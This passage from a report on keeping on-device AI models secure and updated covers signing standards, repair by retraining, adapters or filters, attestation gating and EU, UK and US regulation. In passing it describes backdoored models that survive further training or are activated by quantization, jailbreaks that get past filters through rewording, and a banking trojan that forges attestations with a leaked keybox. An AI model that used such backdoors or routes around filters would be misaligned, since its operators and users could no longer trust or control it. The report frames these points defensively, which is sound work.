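The developer would probably miss the fault. Starting with 10% of the phones for each variant would include 200 phones with this variant and raise the chance of detecting the fault to 98%.

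### What the update standards add

A developer doesn't have to design all this from scratch. The Update Framework (TUF), which came out of academic research around 2010, limits the damage when someone steals a signing key. It divides the work among four kinds of key:

- Root keys determine which other keys are valid. Their holders normally keep them offline, and TUF can require several people to sign each change.
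- Targets keys sign the list of available files and their hashes.
- The snapshot key signs a record of which lists belong together, so an attacker can't combine an old list with a new one.
- The timestamp key signs a short-lived notice of the latest snapshot. If the notice expires and no new one arrives, the device can tell that someone may be blocking its updates.

An ordinary signature would not reveal this last attack, because the old file on the device is still genuine. TUF therefore suits security fixes, where an attacker may gain more from delaying an update than from forging one.

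Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers. It uses two servers, an image repository that holds all the genuine software, signed with offline keys, and a director that chooses which software each car should install. The car's main computers accept a file only if both servers approve it. An attacker who breaks into the director alone can't install forged software, but might choose a bad combination of genuine files. Each computer also reports which software it has, so a carmaker can avoid sending a new AI model for the camera to a car whose driver software is too old to run it properly.

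The SUIT standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) are for much smaller devices, such as sensors with little memory. A SUIT manifest is a compact signed file that describes an update and the steps for installing it: check that the hardware matches, download the file, verify it, install it and start it. One manifest can cover several parts, so a factory sensor can receive a new model together with the runtime it needs. Each manifest has a sequence number, and the device rejects any manifest with a lower number than the last.

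These three standards cover delivery, while model signing from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, covers where a model came from. The developer lists the hashes of all the model's files, including the weights and settings, and signs the list. They can use their own key or a free service called Sigstore, which links the signature to a verified identity and records it in a public log. The signature has no expiry date and doesn't stop anyone from offering an old model, so it complements TUF but can't replace it.

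Converting a model changes its files, so a signature on the original doesn't cover the converted versions. For example, a volunteer who converts a signed model to GGUF produces a file that the original developer never approved. The developer can instead verify the original, convert it on a trusted computer, and sign each version. Even then, a signature shows only who approved the file, so a model with a hidden backdoor can still have a valid one.

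### Repairing a model's behaviour

Programmers can often fix a memory flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a model that misses melanomas or follows a dangerous request has no faulty line to correct, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights. Developers can instead retrain the model, add a small adapter, or filter its inputs and outputs.

Retraining changes the weights themselves. If the skin app often misses melanomas under fingernails, the developer could collect more photos of such cases, train the classifier further and ship a new file. This can fix the cause, but it takes time and can make the model worse at something else. It may also fix only part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues trained backdoored image models a little further, the backdoors became much weaker but didn't disappear.

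An adapter adjusts a model without replacing it. The most common type, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow grids of numbers to a large grid of original weights:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 32,768 weights, or 0.8% as many. The developer can therefore send a much smaller file than a full update would require.

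However, an adapter works properly only with the model it was made for. Apple let developers make adapters for its built-in language model with a toolkit that, according to Apple, matched one specific version of the model. Developers had to retrain their adapters whenever Apple changed the model. According to a June 2026 reply, apparently from Apple staff, in the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems. Developers who used an adapter to correct the model's behaviour now have to find another method.

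A developer can add filters without changing the model. An input filter blocks certain requests before they reach the model, and an output filter checks the model's answers. The skin app could detect photos of fingernails and tell the user to see a dermatologist instead of showing a diagnosis. The developer could release this filter within days and retrain the classifier while it is in place. For a language model, a filter might block a known jailbreak, but attackers often get past such filters by rewording the request. Filters also block some harmless requests.

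Google has all three options for Gemini Nano. AICore holds the model's weights and adapters and checks both inputs and outputs for safety.

Whichever method a developer chooses, they have to rebuild and test the repair for every variant, and the skin app may have 30. An adapter trained with the full-precision model may not fully correct a 4-bit variant, because rounding has changed that variant's weights. A filter that acts when the model is less than 90% confident will catch different photos on different variants. If the developer fixes the Android variants first, iPhone users keep the faulty behaviour until their variants are fixed too.

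These repairs don't reach stolen copies, and a person who has extracted the model can also remove its adapter and filters.

### How long old models stay in use

Some devices download an update on the first day, while others are switched off, full or offline. Suppose that 5% of the devices that are still outdated update each day. After 30 days, the outdated share is:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

Out of a million phones, about 215,000 still have the old model. Half of the phones get the new model within two weeks, and 99% get it within 90 days.

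This estimate is optimistic, because some devices never update. If 10% of phones never do and the rest update at the same rate, about 29% are outdated after 30 days. Staged release also delays updates. If a developer spends the first week testing the update on a tiny share of phones, the others have only 23 days to update, and about 31% are still outdated on day 30 even if every phone eventually updates.

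A developer can shorten this period by making the old model stop working. For instance, the app could require a fresh signed permission every seven days. But a user who spends two weeks without a network would lose the feature, even though working offline may be why they chose a local model.

### How a server checks a device before releasing a model

Developers can also withhold a model from devices that lack security fixes, which is known as gating. Every phone can download an encrypted model through Google Play, and a server then gives the decryption key only to phones that pass a check. The key is tiny, so sending it adds little to the developer's costs.

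Android has supported key attestation since version 7.0, according to Google's *Key and ID attestation*. A server can use it as follows:

1. The server sends the phone a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.
2. The phone's secure hardware creates a new key pair and signs a certificate for it. The certificate includes the random number, the patch levels and whether the phone started with approved software.
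3. The server checks the chain of signatures up to Google's root key. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says it must also check that nobody has revoked any of the keys in the chain.
4. The server compares the patch levels with the developer's minimum.
5. If the phone passes, the server encrypts the model's key so that only this phone's secure hardware can unlock it.

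The certificate gives Android's own patch level only as a year and month, so a server can't use it to tell a partial patch level from a complete one. It gives a separate, full date for the chip vendor's software, which is more relevant to GPU and NPU drivers, but even that date depends on what the device maker has declared. Maar and colleagues found drivers that were many months behind, and a server that relied on dates could approve phones with these outdated drivers.

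Many developers use Google's Play Integrity service instead of checking certificates themselves. Google evaluates the phone and returns a simple result. On Android 13 and later, the strictest level requires a security update from the past year. This excludes phones whose updates stopped long ago, but a phone that is eleven months behind can still pass.

Withholding keys from unpatched devices protects a new model better than one already on the device, because it can't remove copies someone has already made.

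### Leaked attestation keys and compromised phones

Attestation fails if its signing key leaks. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that some Android device makers have failed to protect their keyboxes, the packages of attestation keys and certificates they put on phones. Anyone with a leaked keybox can produce genuine-looking attestations for an altered or unpatched phone. The server can detect this only by checking whether Google has revoked the keys.

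ThreatFabric's *Hirudo* (October 2026) describes a banking trojan of the same name that removes a victim's banking app and installs an altered copy that disables the bank's security checks, including Play Integrity. The attackers had prepared copies of eight Indonesian apps. In November, Adolphi reported in Promon's *Watching the apps we protect* that a leaked attestation keybox had been found with the malware. Promon told Google about the leak and recreated the attack to test its own product.

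Talsec's *[Alert] Hirudo*, from another security company, says that Hirudo used the keybox to sign false attestations and that the keybox's certificates were already on Google's revocation list. A server that checked the list would have rejected the attestations, but one that checked only the signatures could have accepted them. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but Google also advises checking the revocation list.

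Revoking a key can hurt honest users. Older Android phones often share an attestation key with at least 100,000 others, so that websites can't use it to track one person. If one copy leaks and Google revokes the key, all those phones can fail the check. Newer phones get short-lived certificates over the network, so the certificates can be replaced after a leak.

Cryptocurrency wallets have had a similar problem. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that attackers stole the key that the manufacturer, Keystone, used to prove its wallets were genuine. Counterfeit wallets could then pass the verification check.

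An attacker may not need a stolen key. Attestation mainly describes the software a phone started with, so someone who takes over the kernel after startup can still get a genuine certificate. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, used this weakness to make fake photos pass as real ones from a Pixel's camera. He wrote in August that people could already take full control of fully patched Pixel phones, and that updates cannot prevent some hardware attacks.

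Withholding models from unpatched devices is weak protection against a determined thief who owns the phone and needs only one copy of the model. It works better against large-scale copying from old phones with well-known flaws, provided the server checks for revoked keys.

### Old phones and alternative operating systems

Critics object that attestation gives Google and device makers too much power over which phones people can use. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) traces the problem to the replacement of SafetyNet, an earlier service that Google shut down completely in January 2025. Doctorow's *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (2026) criticises an experimental Google check that would let companies block people who use independent versions of Android. Many of these people chose those versions to avoid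 tracking and advertisements.

In *Google's Play Integrity Is Locking Privacy-Focused Android Users Out of Cars*, Faisal (2026) writes that users of GrapheneOS and LineageOS, another Android-based system, report that they can't use some banking, government identity and car apps, including Volkswagen's. Faisal argues that these systems are often more secure than phones that pass the Play Integrity check.

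That argument is convincing for GrapheneOS, which ships fixes quickly and can verify its own software when the phone starts. It is less clear for LineageOS. People often install LineageOS on phones that no longer get official updates, so it may have newer fixes than the manufacturer's system. But most installations leave the phone's startup protection unlocked, so a remote server can't rely on what the phone reports.

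Defenders of gating can reply that a model's owner has no duty to send valuable weights to a phone that can't protect them. They can add that attestation doesn't have to exclude alternative operating systems. GrapheneOS publishes the keys that identify its official versions, and a developer who checks Android's certificates directly can add those keys to the list of approved software. The exclusion comes from Play Integrity, which requires Google to certify the system. But approving other systems takes extra work, which a small developer may not do.

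This reply doesn't help someone with an old phone that will never get another update. The case for excluding them depends on whom the patch requirement is meant to protect. The requirement is a reasonable, though imperfect, way to keep secret weights from thieves. When the aim is to protect the user, it seems better to explain the risk and let them choose. A person who can't afford a new phone may lose more from missing a melanoma than from the small chance that malware reads a photo of their mole. A patch requirement also makes little sense for an open model such as Gemma 4.

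### Disabling a feature or moving it to the cloud

When a phone fails the check, the developer can switch the AI feature off or run it on a server. Switching it off takes little work and immediately removes the risk from that feature, such as a runtime flaw that a malicious photo could exploit. The user loses the feature, but their data stays on the phone.

A cloud version keeps the feature available without sending the model's weights to the insecure phone. But the photo leaves the device, the user needs a network connection, and the developer has to pay for the servers. The developer of the skin app should ask users for permission before switching them to the cloud version, because they may have chosen the app so that nobody else would receive their medical photos.

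Moving a model from an unpatched phone to the cloud doesn't fix vulnerabilities in the phone's system software. Malware that controls the kernel through a flawed driver can still read a photo before a diagnostic app sends it and change the diagnosis that comes back. A cloud version therefore protects the model's owner more than the user, unless the vulnerability is in the app's own model or runtime.

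Google already lets apps use its cloud models when Gemini Nano isn't available on a phone. Developers can protect these requests with attestation services such as Play Integrity, but a person whose phone fails the check may then lose access to the cloud version as well. The cloud is an alternative for users of old phones only if its requirements are looser than those for the on-device model. Looser requirements can be safe, because a server can limit the number of requests from each account without relying on the phone's security.

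Medical apps could also offer a simpler local model that contains nothing valuable. It would be less accurate, and the developer would have to say so clearly, but it would work offline and keep the photo private.

### Replacing the keys that check updates

All these protections rely on digital signatures. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the most common types by solving the mathematical problems that secure them, so device makers have good reason to switch to the US post-quantum standards, which should resist such attacks. Switching is easy for some parts of a device but nearly impossible for others.

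The skin app checks its model's signature with ordinary code, so the developer can add a new algorithm and key in an app update. The phone's startup checks are much harder to change. The first program that runs is usually stored in permanent memory inside the chip, and the maker records a fingerprint of its public key in fuses that can change only once. That program checks the next one, which checks the operating system. An update can replace the later checks but not the first, unless the chip's designers provided for a second algorithm and key.

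An attacker who can forge the old type of signature may be able to replace the first program the chip checks with one that skips every newer check. Post-quantum signatures on the operating system or the model still help against forged downloads, but they can't fully protect a device whose first check relies on the old type.

A device uses its old key to verify the update that contains its new one, so the maker has to deliver that update while signatures made with the old key can still be trusted. After that, an attacker could forge an update containing their own key. Devices that are offline or in storage during the changeover may miss the update.

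The new signatures are also larger. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, is 2,420 bytes. The extra size makes no practical difference when updating a model of several gigabytes, but it can be a problem for a sensor with a few kilobytes of free memory.

Old keys can stay in use for a long time even when the algorithm doesn't change. Google introduced a new root key for Android attestation, and many newer phones had switched to it by 10 April 2026. Bayton, a site about managing Android devices, advises companies to accept both the old and new roots, because older phones with factory-installed keys can't switch. Cybersecurity News' *Microsoft Releases Update for Windows 11, version 25H2 and 24H2 Systems* (2026) reported a warning that the certificates most Windows devices use for Secure Boot, which checks software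 at startup, were about to expire. Windows can install new certificates because PCs keep them in rewritable memory, but some PCs need a firmware update from their maker first.

For new products, makers can choose chips that support post-quantum signatures from the first startup check, or at least have room for a second key. During the changeover, they can also sign each update with both an old and a new algorithm. New devices would require both signatures, while old ones would check only the one they support. A factory camera with a single fixed key would keep working, but its protection would be only as strong as the old algorithm until someone replaced the hardware.

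## What regulators require of device makers

Until recently, a company could sell a phone or camera in most countries without promising any security updates. The EU now has the strictest general law on the subject, and most of it takes effect in December 2027. Narrower rules cover phones, medical devices and cars. Few of these rules mention AI models, so device makers often have to work out how a law about software applies to model weights.

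### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, including phones, laptops, home cameras, industrial controllers and most commercial apps. It applies to any company that sells such a product in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

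The maker has to fix flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. For example, a factory camera that customers can reasonably expect to use for ten years should get about ten years of support. At the time of purchase, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release or until support ends, whichever is later.

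The Act's first annex, which the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, lists the technical requirements. Makers must fix flaws without delay and provide the updates free. Where technically feasible, they must also offer security updates separately from new features, so a maker shouldn't hold back a driver fix until its next AI model is ready.

The Act also bars makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. This could matter a lot for phones, because Maar and colleagues found publicly known, highly critical driver flaws in more than half of the recent Android devices they checked. The Act counts a flaw as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions, so makers will probably dispute individual cases.

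Each maker needs a software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the components in its product. The inventory must list at least the top-level components, those the maker includes directly. If an app uses llama.cpp through a separate Android package, the developer could meet this minimum by listing the package without llama.cpp, but might then overlook a flaw in llama.cpp. The maker doesn't have to publish the inventory, but market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can ask to see it.

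The rules on third-party components matter most for AI features, because many companies write the software that a model runs on. A maker must check the components it uses, including free ones. If it finds a flaw in one, it has to tell whoever maintains the component, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. A phone maker therefore remains responsible for a flaw in a driver even if the chip vendor hasn't sent a new one.

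Chips and software sold separately also count as products, so chip vendors have their own duties. This should help phone makers get fixes, although the Act doesn't set a number of days for passing a fix along the supply chain.

The maximum fine for breaking the main rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own laws. The skin cancer app is normally a medical device because it offers a diagnosis, so the Act covers the phone but not the app.

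### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, as well as severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
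| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The maker submits each report once, through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national security response team in the country where the maker has its main EU base. That team passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is sold. The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves.

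Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the deadline for reporting an exploited flaw starts when the device maker becomes aware of the exploitation. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from the German security company SCHUTZWERK, explains how the European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 defines awareness. The maker must assess a suspicious sign without delay, and it becomes aware once that assessment shows, with reasonable certainty, that someone is exploiting the flaw in its own product. A public report of a flaw therefore doesn't start the deadline by itself. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

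The reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before September 2026 and continues after support ends. A maker may therefore have to warn the authorities and its customers about an attack on an old camera that it has no duty to patch.

As the Act is written, its penalty rules apply only from 11 December 2027, so until then a maker that misses a reporting deadline faces little risk of a fine under the Act.

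### A worked case: an exploited driver flaw in a camera

Suppose a Dutch company sells a home security camera across the EU. The camera detects people with a small model that runs on an NPU, and a chip vendor in Taiwan supplies the driver. On Monday 5 October 2026 at 9 a.m., a researcher tells the company that criminals are using a flaw in the driver to take over cameras.

The company needs to find out whether its firmware contains the flawed code, whether an attacker can reach that code and whether anyone has done so. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday 6 October, its engineers find the attackers' program on a customer's camera. The early warning is due by the same time on Wednesday 7 October and the fuller notification by the same time on Friday 9 October. If the company releases fixed firmware on 30 October, its final report is due by 13 November.

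The duties of the other companies are less obvious. The table gives the most likely reading of the Act, but the entries for the chip vendor are an inference:

| Company | Must it report? | Must it provide a fix under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera maker | Yes | Only for cameras it places on the market from 11 December 2027 |
| Chip vendor | Probably, if it sells the chip or driver in the EU itself | Probably, for chips and drivers it places on the EU market from the same date |
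| Another camera maker with the same driver but no attacks | No | Same as the first camera maker |
| Open-source developers of the camera's inference runtime | No, because the flaw isn't in their code | No |

The third row follows from the Commission's final guidance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker has to report a flaw in a third-party component only if someone has exploited it in the maker's own product. If ten brands sell cameras with the same flaw and attackers exploit it in only one brand's cameras, only that brand has to report it.

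The Dutch company has to report the attack in October 2026, but the Act doesn't yet require it to release a fix. It must tell its customers about the flaw and could advise them to disconnect the camera. Other laws, such as consumer protection rules, may still require a repair.

The date also matters for each individual camera. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, published in March 2026, explains that a company places hardware on the market one unit at a time. A camera first supplied in November 2027 won't come with a legal right to fixes under the Act, while an identical one first supplied in January 2028 will. Both cameras use the same firmware, so a fix for one should be easy to offer for the other.

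If the same attack happened in 2028, the company would have to fix the newer cameras even if the chip vendor had stopped maintaining the driver. It could write its own fix, or turn off the NPU and run the model more slowly on the main processor. If neither worked, it might have to withdraw or recall the cameras. The safest approach is to choose a chip only after its vendor has committed to maintaining the driver for the camera's whole support period.

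### Objections from manufacturers and open-source developers

DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, asked the Commission in *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) to clarify when a maker "becomes aware" of an attack, how the Act treats older products and how companies can avoid reporting the same event several times.

The Commission has answered the first of these questions fairly well. A maker has time to check a report before the 24 hours begin, and the law firm Lewis Silkin writes that the test for when they begin matches those in the EU's data protection and network security laws. TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* explains that the wider duties generally apply to older products only if the maker substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. Duplicate reporting is only partly solved.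 One report is enough for the Cyber Resilience Act, but an attack that exposes customers' video may also require a report to a data protection authority.

In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security specialists raised a more serious objection, warning that the Act would give many government bodies information about unpatched flaws. Attackers could steal this information, and intelligence agencies could use it.

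The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but added some protections. The early warning requires very little technical detail. A national team can delay passing a report to other countries when there is a good security reason, and in the most sensitive cases ENISA initially receives only general information. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it, because the first national team still receives the report. That risk seems greater with Android's private bulletins, since far more people can read them.

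The Act defines active exploitation as a "malicious actor" using a flaw without the system owner's permission. It is therefore unclear whether a maker would have to report a flaw used by a government, for example by police under a warrant.

Open-source developers worried that they could become legally responsible for free code that companies put into commercial products. The final Act addresses most of this concern. It doesn't apply to people who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for. It also generally doesn't cover a free component that other companies build into their products, unless the component's original developer makes money from it.

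Foundations and companies that provide long-term support for such projects can count as "open-source software stewards". They have lighter duties and don't face fines under the Act. It is less clear when their reporting duties begin. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* lists stewards alongside manufacturers, while ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says stewards will use the platform "once applicable". The page's wording fits the Act better, because the article on stewards applies from December 2027.

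SCHUTZWERK notes that a company that gives software away may still have manufacturer's duties if it also sells a paid version or uses the free one to sell other services. A company that offers both a free and a paid inference runtime should therefore check whether it has these duties for each version.

### The reporting platform's first months

The platform opened on time, on 11 September 2026, and ENISA released version 1.3 on 4 November. SCHUTZWERK reports that a company can submit its first report before the authorities have finished checking its representative's account. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page provides an emergency email address for use when the platform is offline, but makers still have to submit the official report once the platform is working again.

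At launch, the reporting form didn't record when a maker became aware of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Without that time, the authorities can't tell from the form whether the maker met the 24-hour deadline. Makers therefore need to keep their own record of when they received the first sign of an attack, what they checked and when they became reasonably certain.

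The platform also accepted only mandatory reports at first. cyberresilienceact.eu reports that ENISA postponed voluntary reporting without giving a date. So the second camera maker in the example couldn't use the platform to warn that its cameras had the same flaw, but it could still contact a national response team directly.

It is too early to tell whether the reports are making devices safer. ENISA has until September 2028 to deliver its first report on trends. Some information may reach the public sooner, because ENISA can add a flaw to the EU's vulnerability database after a fix is available. But Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* points out that this isn't automatic.

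### Whether a bundled model is part of the product

The Act defines software as computer code. A model file contains a graph of operations, which closely resembles code, but it consists mostly of weights, which look more like data. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether the file counts as software.

For a model that comes with a device, it probably doesn't matter whether the weights count as software or data. The Commission's draft guidance treats software as part of a product if the product needs it to perform its intended functions, even when the customer downloads it separately. A camera sold to detect people needs its model to do so, and it would be odd to require the maker to protect the runtime but not the model file it loads. The annex also requires makers to protect stored data against unauthorised changes, which would cover the weights even if they are only data.

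The same reasoning gives likely answers for other models:

| Model | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Installed in the camera at the factory | Part of the camera |
| Downloaded later from the camera maker for an advertised feature | Part of the camera |
| Included in another company's phone app | Part of the app, not the phone |
| Chosen by the user from a public collection | Not part of the device |
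| Run on the camera maker's own server for one of the camera's functions | Part of the camera, as "remote data processing" |

The Act can still cover a model that has been moved to the cloud (last row). If the camera maker wrote the cloud software, or someone wrote it under the maker's responsibility, and one of the camera's functions depends on it, the maker has to protect it as part of the product. If the maker uses another company's general AI service instead, it has to check that service as it would any other external dependency.

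Lawyers and security companies disagree about whether servers that deliver updates are part of the product. SCHUTZWERK says a server is part of the product if the maker operates it, while the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that systems for distributing updates aren't remote data processing. The maker needs a secure way to deliver updates in either case, so the dispute mostly affects how much of the server the maker has to document and assess.

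### When a model update is a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change that affects a product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The maker must then reassess the product as if it were new. According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, whoever makes or commissions the change legally becomes the manufacturer. A company that buys ordinary cameras and installs a new face recognition model on them could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties.

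According to SCHUTZWERK, an ordinary security update that reduces risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged is generally not a substantial modification. The size of the update doesn't determine whether it qualifies. New features are more likely to qualify because they often give attackers more ways into the product. The Act's example of such a feature, given in Prighter's *Recital 39*, is a new input element in an app, which the maker has to protect against harmful input.

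Applied to models, these rules suggest the following answers, though they are inferences and each case would depend on its details:

- Retraining the camera's model to recognise people better in the dark is probably not a substantial modification, because its purpose and its inputs stay the same.
- Replacing it with a model that identifies people by their faces probably is, because the camera now has a different purpose.
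- Adding a language model that follows spoken commands and can unlock a door probably is too, because an attacker could try to control the lock with a recording.
- Converting the same model to 4 bits is usually not, but the maker should test the result, since quantization can activate a hidden backdoor.

Under the Act, a maker that releases a substantially modified version of its software may stop fixing the old one only if users can switch free of charge and without other costs, such as new hardware. This could constrain AI features. If version 2 of an app needs a phone with 12 GB of memory because its language model is larger, the developer has to keep fixing version 1 for people with 8 GB phones until version 1's support period ends.

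The rules also give makers a reason not to add major AI features to older devices. A camera supplied in 2026 gets the Act's full protection only if the maker substantially modifies it after 11 December 2027, so the maker can avoid years of new duties by leaving those features out. Owners would miss out on the features, but they would also avoid new code on a camera that may not get fixes for long.

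### Whether extracting a model counts as a vulnerability or an incident

If a customer exploits a flaw to copy the model from their own camera, the maker probably doesn't have to report it, however valuable the model is. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if a malicious actor uses it without the permission of the system's owner, and the customer owns the camera.

The weakness that allowed the copying could still be a vulnerability, because the definition covers any weakness an attacker can exploit and has no condition about permission. If the customer used a flaw in the TEE, the maker should fix it, since criminals could use the same flaw to steal other people's keys. It is less clear whether storing the model without encryption counts as a vulnerability. A company that gives away its model's weights has hardly failed to protect them, but one that treats them as secret should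 probably consider extraction in its risk assessment.

The definition of a severe incident is broader. It includes events that damage a product's ability to keep "sensitive or important data" confidential, without specifying whose data. A maker could argue that the phrase covers users' data, not its own trade secrets. That reading seems closer to the Act's purpose, but a court might interpret the phrase more broadly.

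If malware uses a driver flaw to copy a model from a user's phone, the phone's maker has to report the flaw. If an attacker breaks into a camera maker's server and replaces the model that customers download, the maker should treat this as a severe incident, because the altered file could be used to attack the runtime and introduce malicious code. Stealing the key that signs the maker's models would create the same danger.

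The Act therefore helps device users much more than it helps model owners. To punish copying, a company will usually need trade secret law, copyright or a contract.

### High-risk AI systems and Article 15

The EU's AI Act deals with attacks on models more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must guard against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality, which could include model extraction.

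Most AI features on phones and cameras aren't high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. An AI system that only provides convenience, helps users or checks quality doesn't count as a safety component if it has no safety role. A factory camera that spots scratched parts would therefore normally not be high-risk on this ground, while one that stops a machine when it sees a hand could still be. A camera that identifies people in a crowd by their faces is generally high-risk because the Act lists remote biometric identification separately.

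The amendment also postponed the rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards. The rules for the listed uses, such as biometric identification, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

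Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets all the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its official declaration shows that it achieves the level of protection in Article 15 of the AI Act. The maker can't rely on good patching alone, because the declaration has to cover the attacks on models that Article 15 names. The maker has to meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

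The skin app's developer can't use this shortcut, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. The developer has to show compliance with the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules directly.

The two laws also define a substantial modification differently. Under the AI Act, a change doesn't count if the developer planned for it in the original assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such exception. A camera maker could include monthly retraining in its AI Act assessment and still have to check each new model under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission said in its draft guidance that it might explain how the two laws apply together, and minutes from one of its expert groups show that this work had advanced. Until the Commission publishes that explanation, makers of high-risk products have to plan for some duplication.

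### EU rules for wireless devices and smartphones

Internet-connected devices with a radio, such as Wi-Fi cameras and phones, have had to meet EU security requirements since 1 August 2025 under a 2022 addition to the Radio Equipment Directive. They must not harm networks, and many must also protect personal data and guard against payment fraud. Most makers follow the EN 18031 technical standards, which include a secure way to install updates. But the rules don't set how many years a maker must provide updates, so a camera with a secure update system may never receive one.

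The EU's ecodesign rules for smartphones and tablets, which took effect on 20 June 2025, are mainly about reducing waste, but they also require operating system updates to remain free and available for at least five years after the maker stops placing the model on the market. If a maker supplies a phone for two years, the first buyers are covered for at least seven years and the last for at least five.

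The duty applies to makers "if they provide" updates. Read literally, this wording stops a maker from charging for updates or giving them to only some owners, but it might not require the maker to produce any. The Cyber Resilience Act should close this gap for phones placed on the market from December 2027.

The ecodesign rules also set a deadline for security updates, which few other laws do. An update must reach users within four months of the public release of its source code. If the code isn't public, the four months start when the operating system's developer releases the update or when the same brand ships it on another product.

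Samsung's official updates typically arrived within about two months, well within the four-month limit, but driver fixes have often taken longer than four months. It is also unclear whether the four-month period begins when a chip vendor releases a corrected driver, since the rule refers to the operating system.

The limit also excludes the time that fixes are kept private before Google publishes them, which can be more than two months. A maker that then took the full four months could deliver a fix over six months after it was ready without breaking the rule.

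### The UK's published support dates and the US label

The UK's product security regime has applied to consumer devices such as phones, cameras and smart speakers since 29 April 2024. Makers may not use the same default password on every device, they must tell people how to report a flaw, and they must publish the date until which they will provide security updates. The regime sets no minimum period for updates, so a company can comply by clearly stating that support ends next month.

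The UK's maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a large company could be fined more in the UK for not publishing the date its security updates end than in the EU for not providing a patch. For smaller companies, the EU's maximum is higher. The UK rules exclude most laptops and desktop computers, as well as medical devices and cars, and don't require makers to report attacks to the government within a fixed time.

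The US has no general law that requires updates for consumer devices. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless products such as home cameras. A code next to the label would lead buyers to a page that explains when support for the device ends and how to use it safely.

The FCC began investigating the scheme's lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, over its connections to China, and UL withdrew in December 2025 before any product had the label. Under an executive order, companies that sell such devices to the federal government should have the label from 4 January 2027, but this depends on a working certification scheme and new purchasing rules. Even if the scheme worked, it wouldn't require makers to fix products they chose not to certify.

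### Medical devices and planned model changes in the US

The US is much stricter about medical devices. Since 2023, companies seeking Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a connected medical device have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a software bill of materials. They must release regular updates to fix known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk, and release fixes for critical flaws as soon as possible. The law doesn't set a minimum number of years for providing these fixes.

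The FDA also has the most practical system for updating models. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the model, how the developer will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without seeking approval again.

Suppose the skin app often misses melanomas under fingernails. Its plan could let the developer retrain the classifier on new photos, as long as the new version detects at least 90% of melanomas in a fixed test set and does no worse than the old one on other parts of the body. The developer could immediately release a version that passes. A version that detects a different disease would be outside the plan and would normally need a new application.

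Developers don't usually need new approval for a change that only improves security, so they can quickly release a fix for the app's copy of the LiteRT runtime. But they still have to check that the new runtime doesn't alter the app's diagnoses. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also named attacks on models, including data poisoning and model theft, and few other regulators have been so specific about theft.

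### Cars, and India's source code checks

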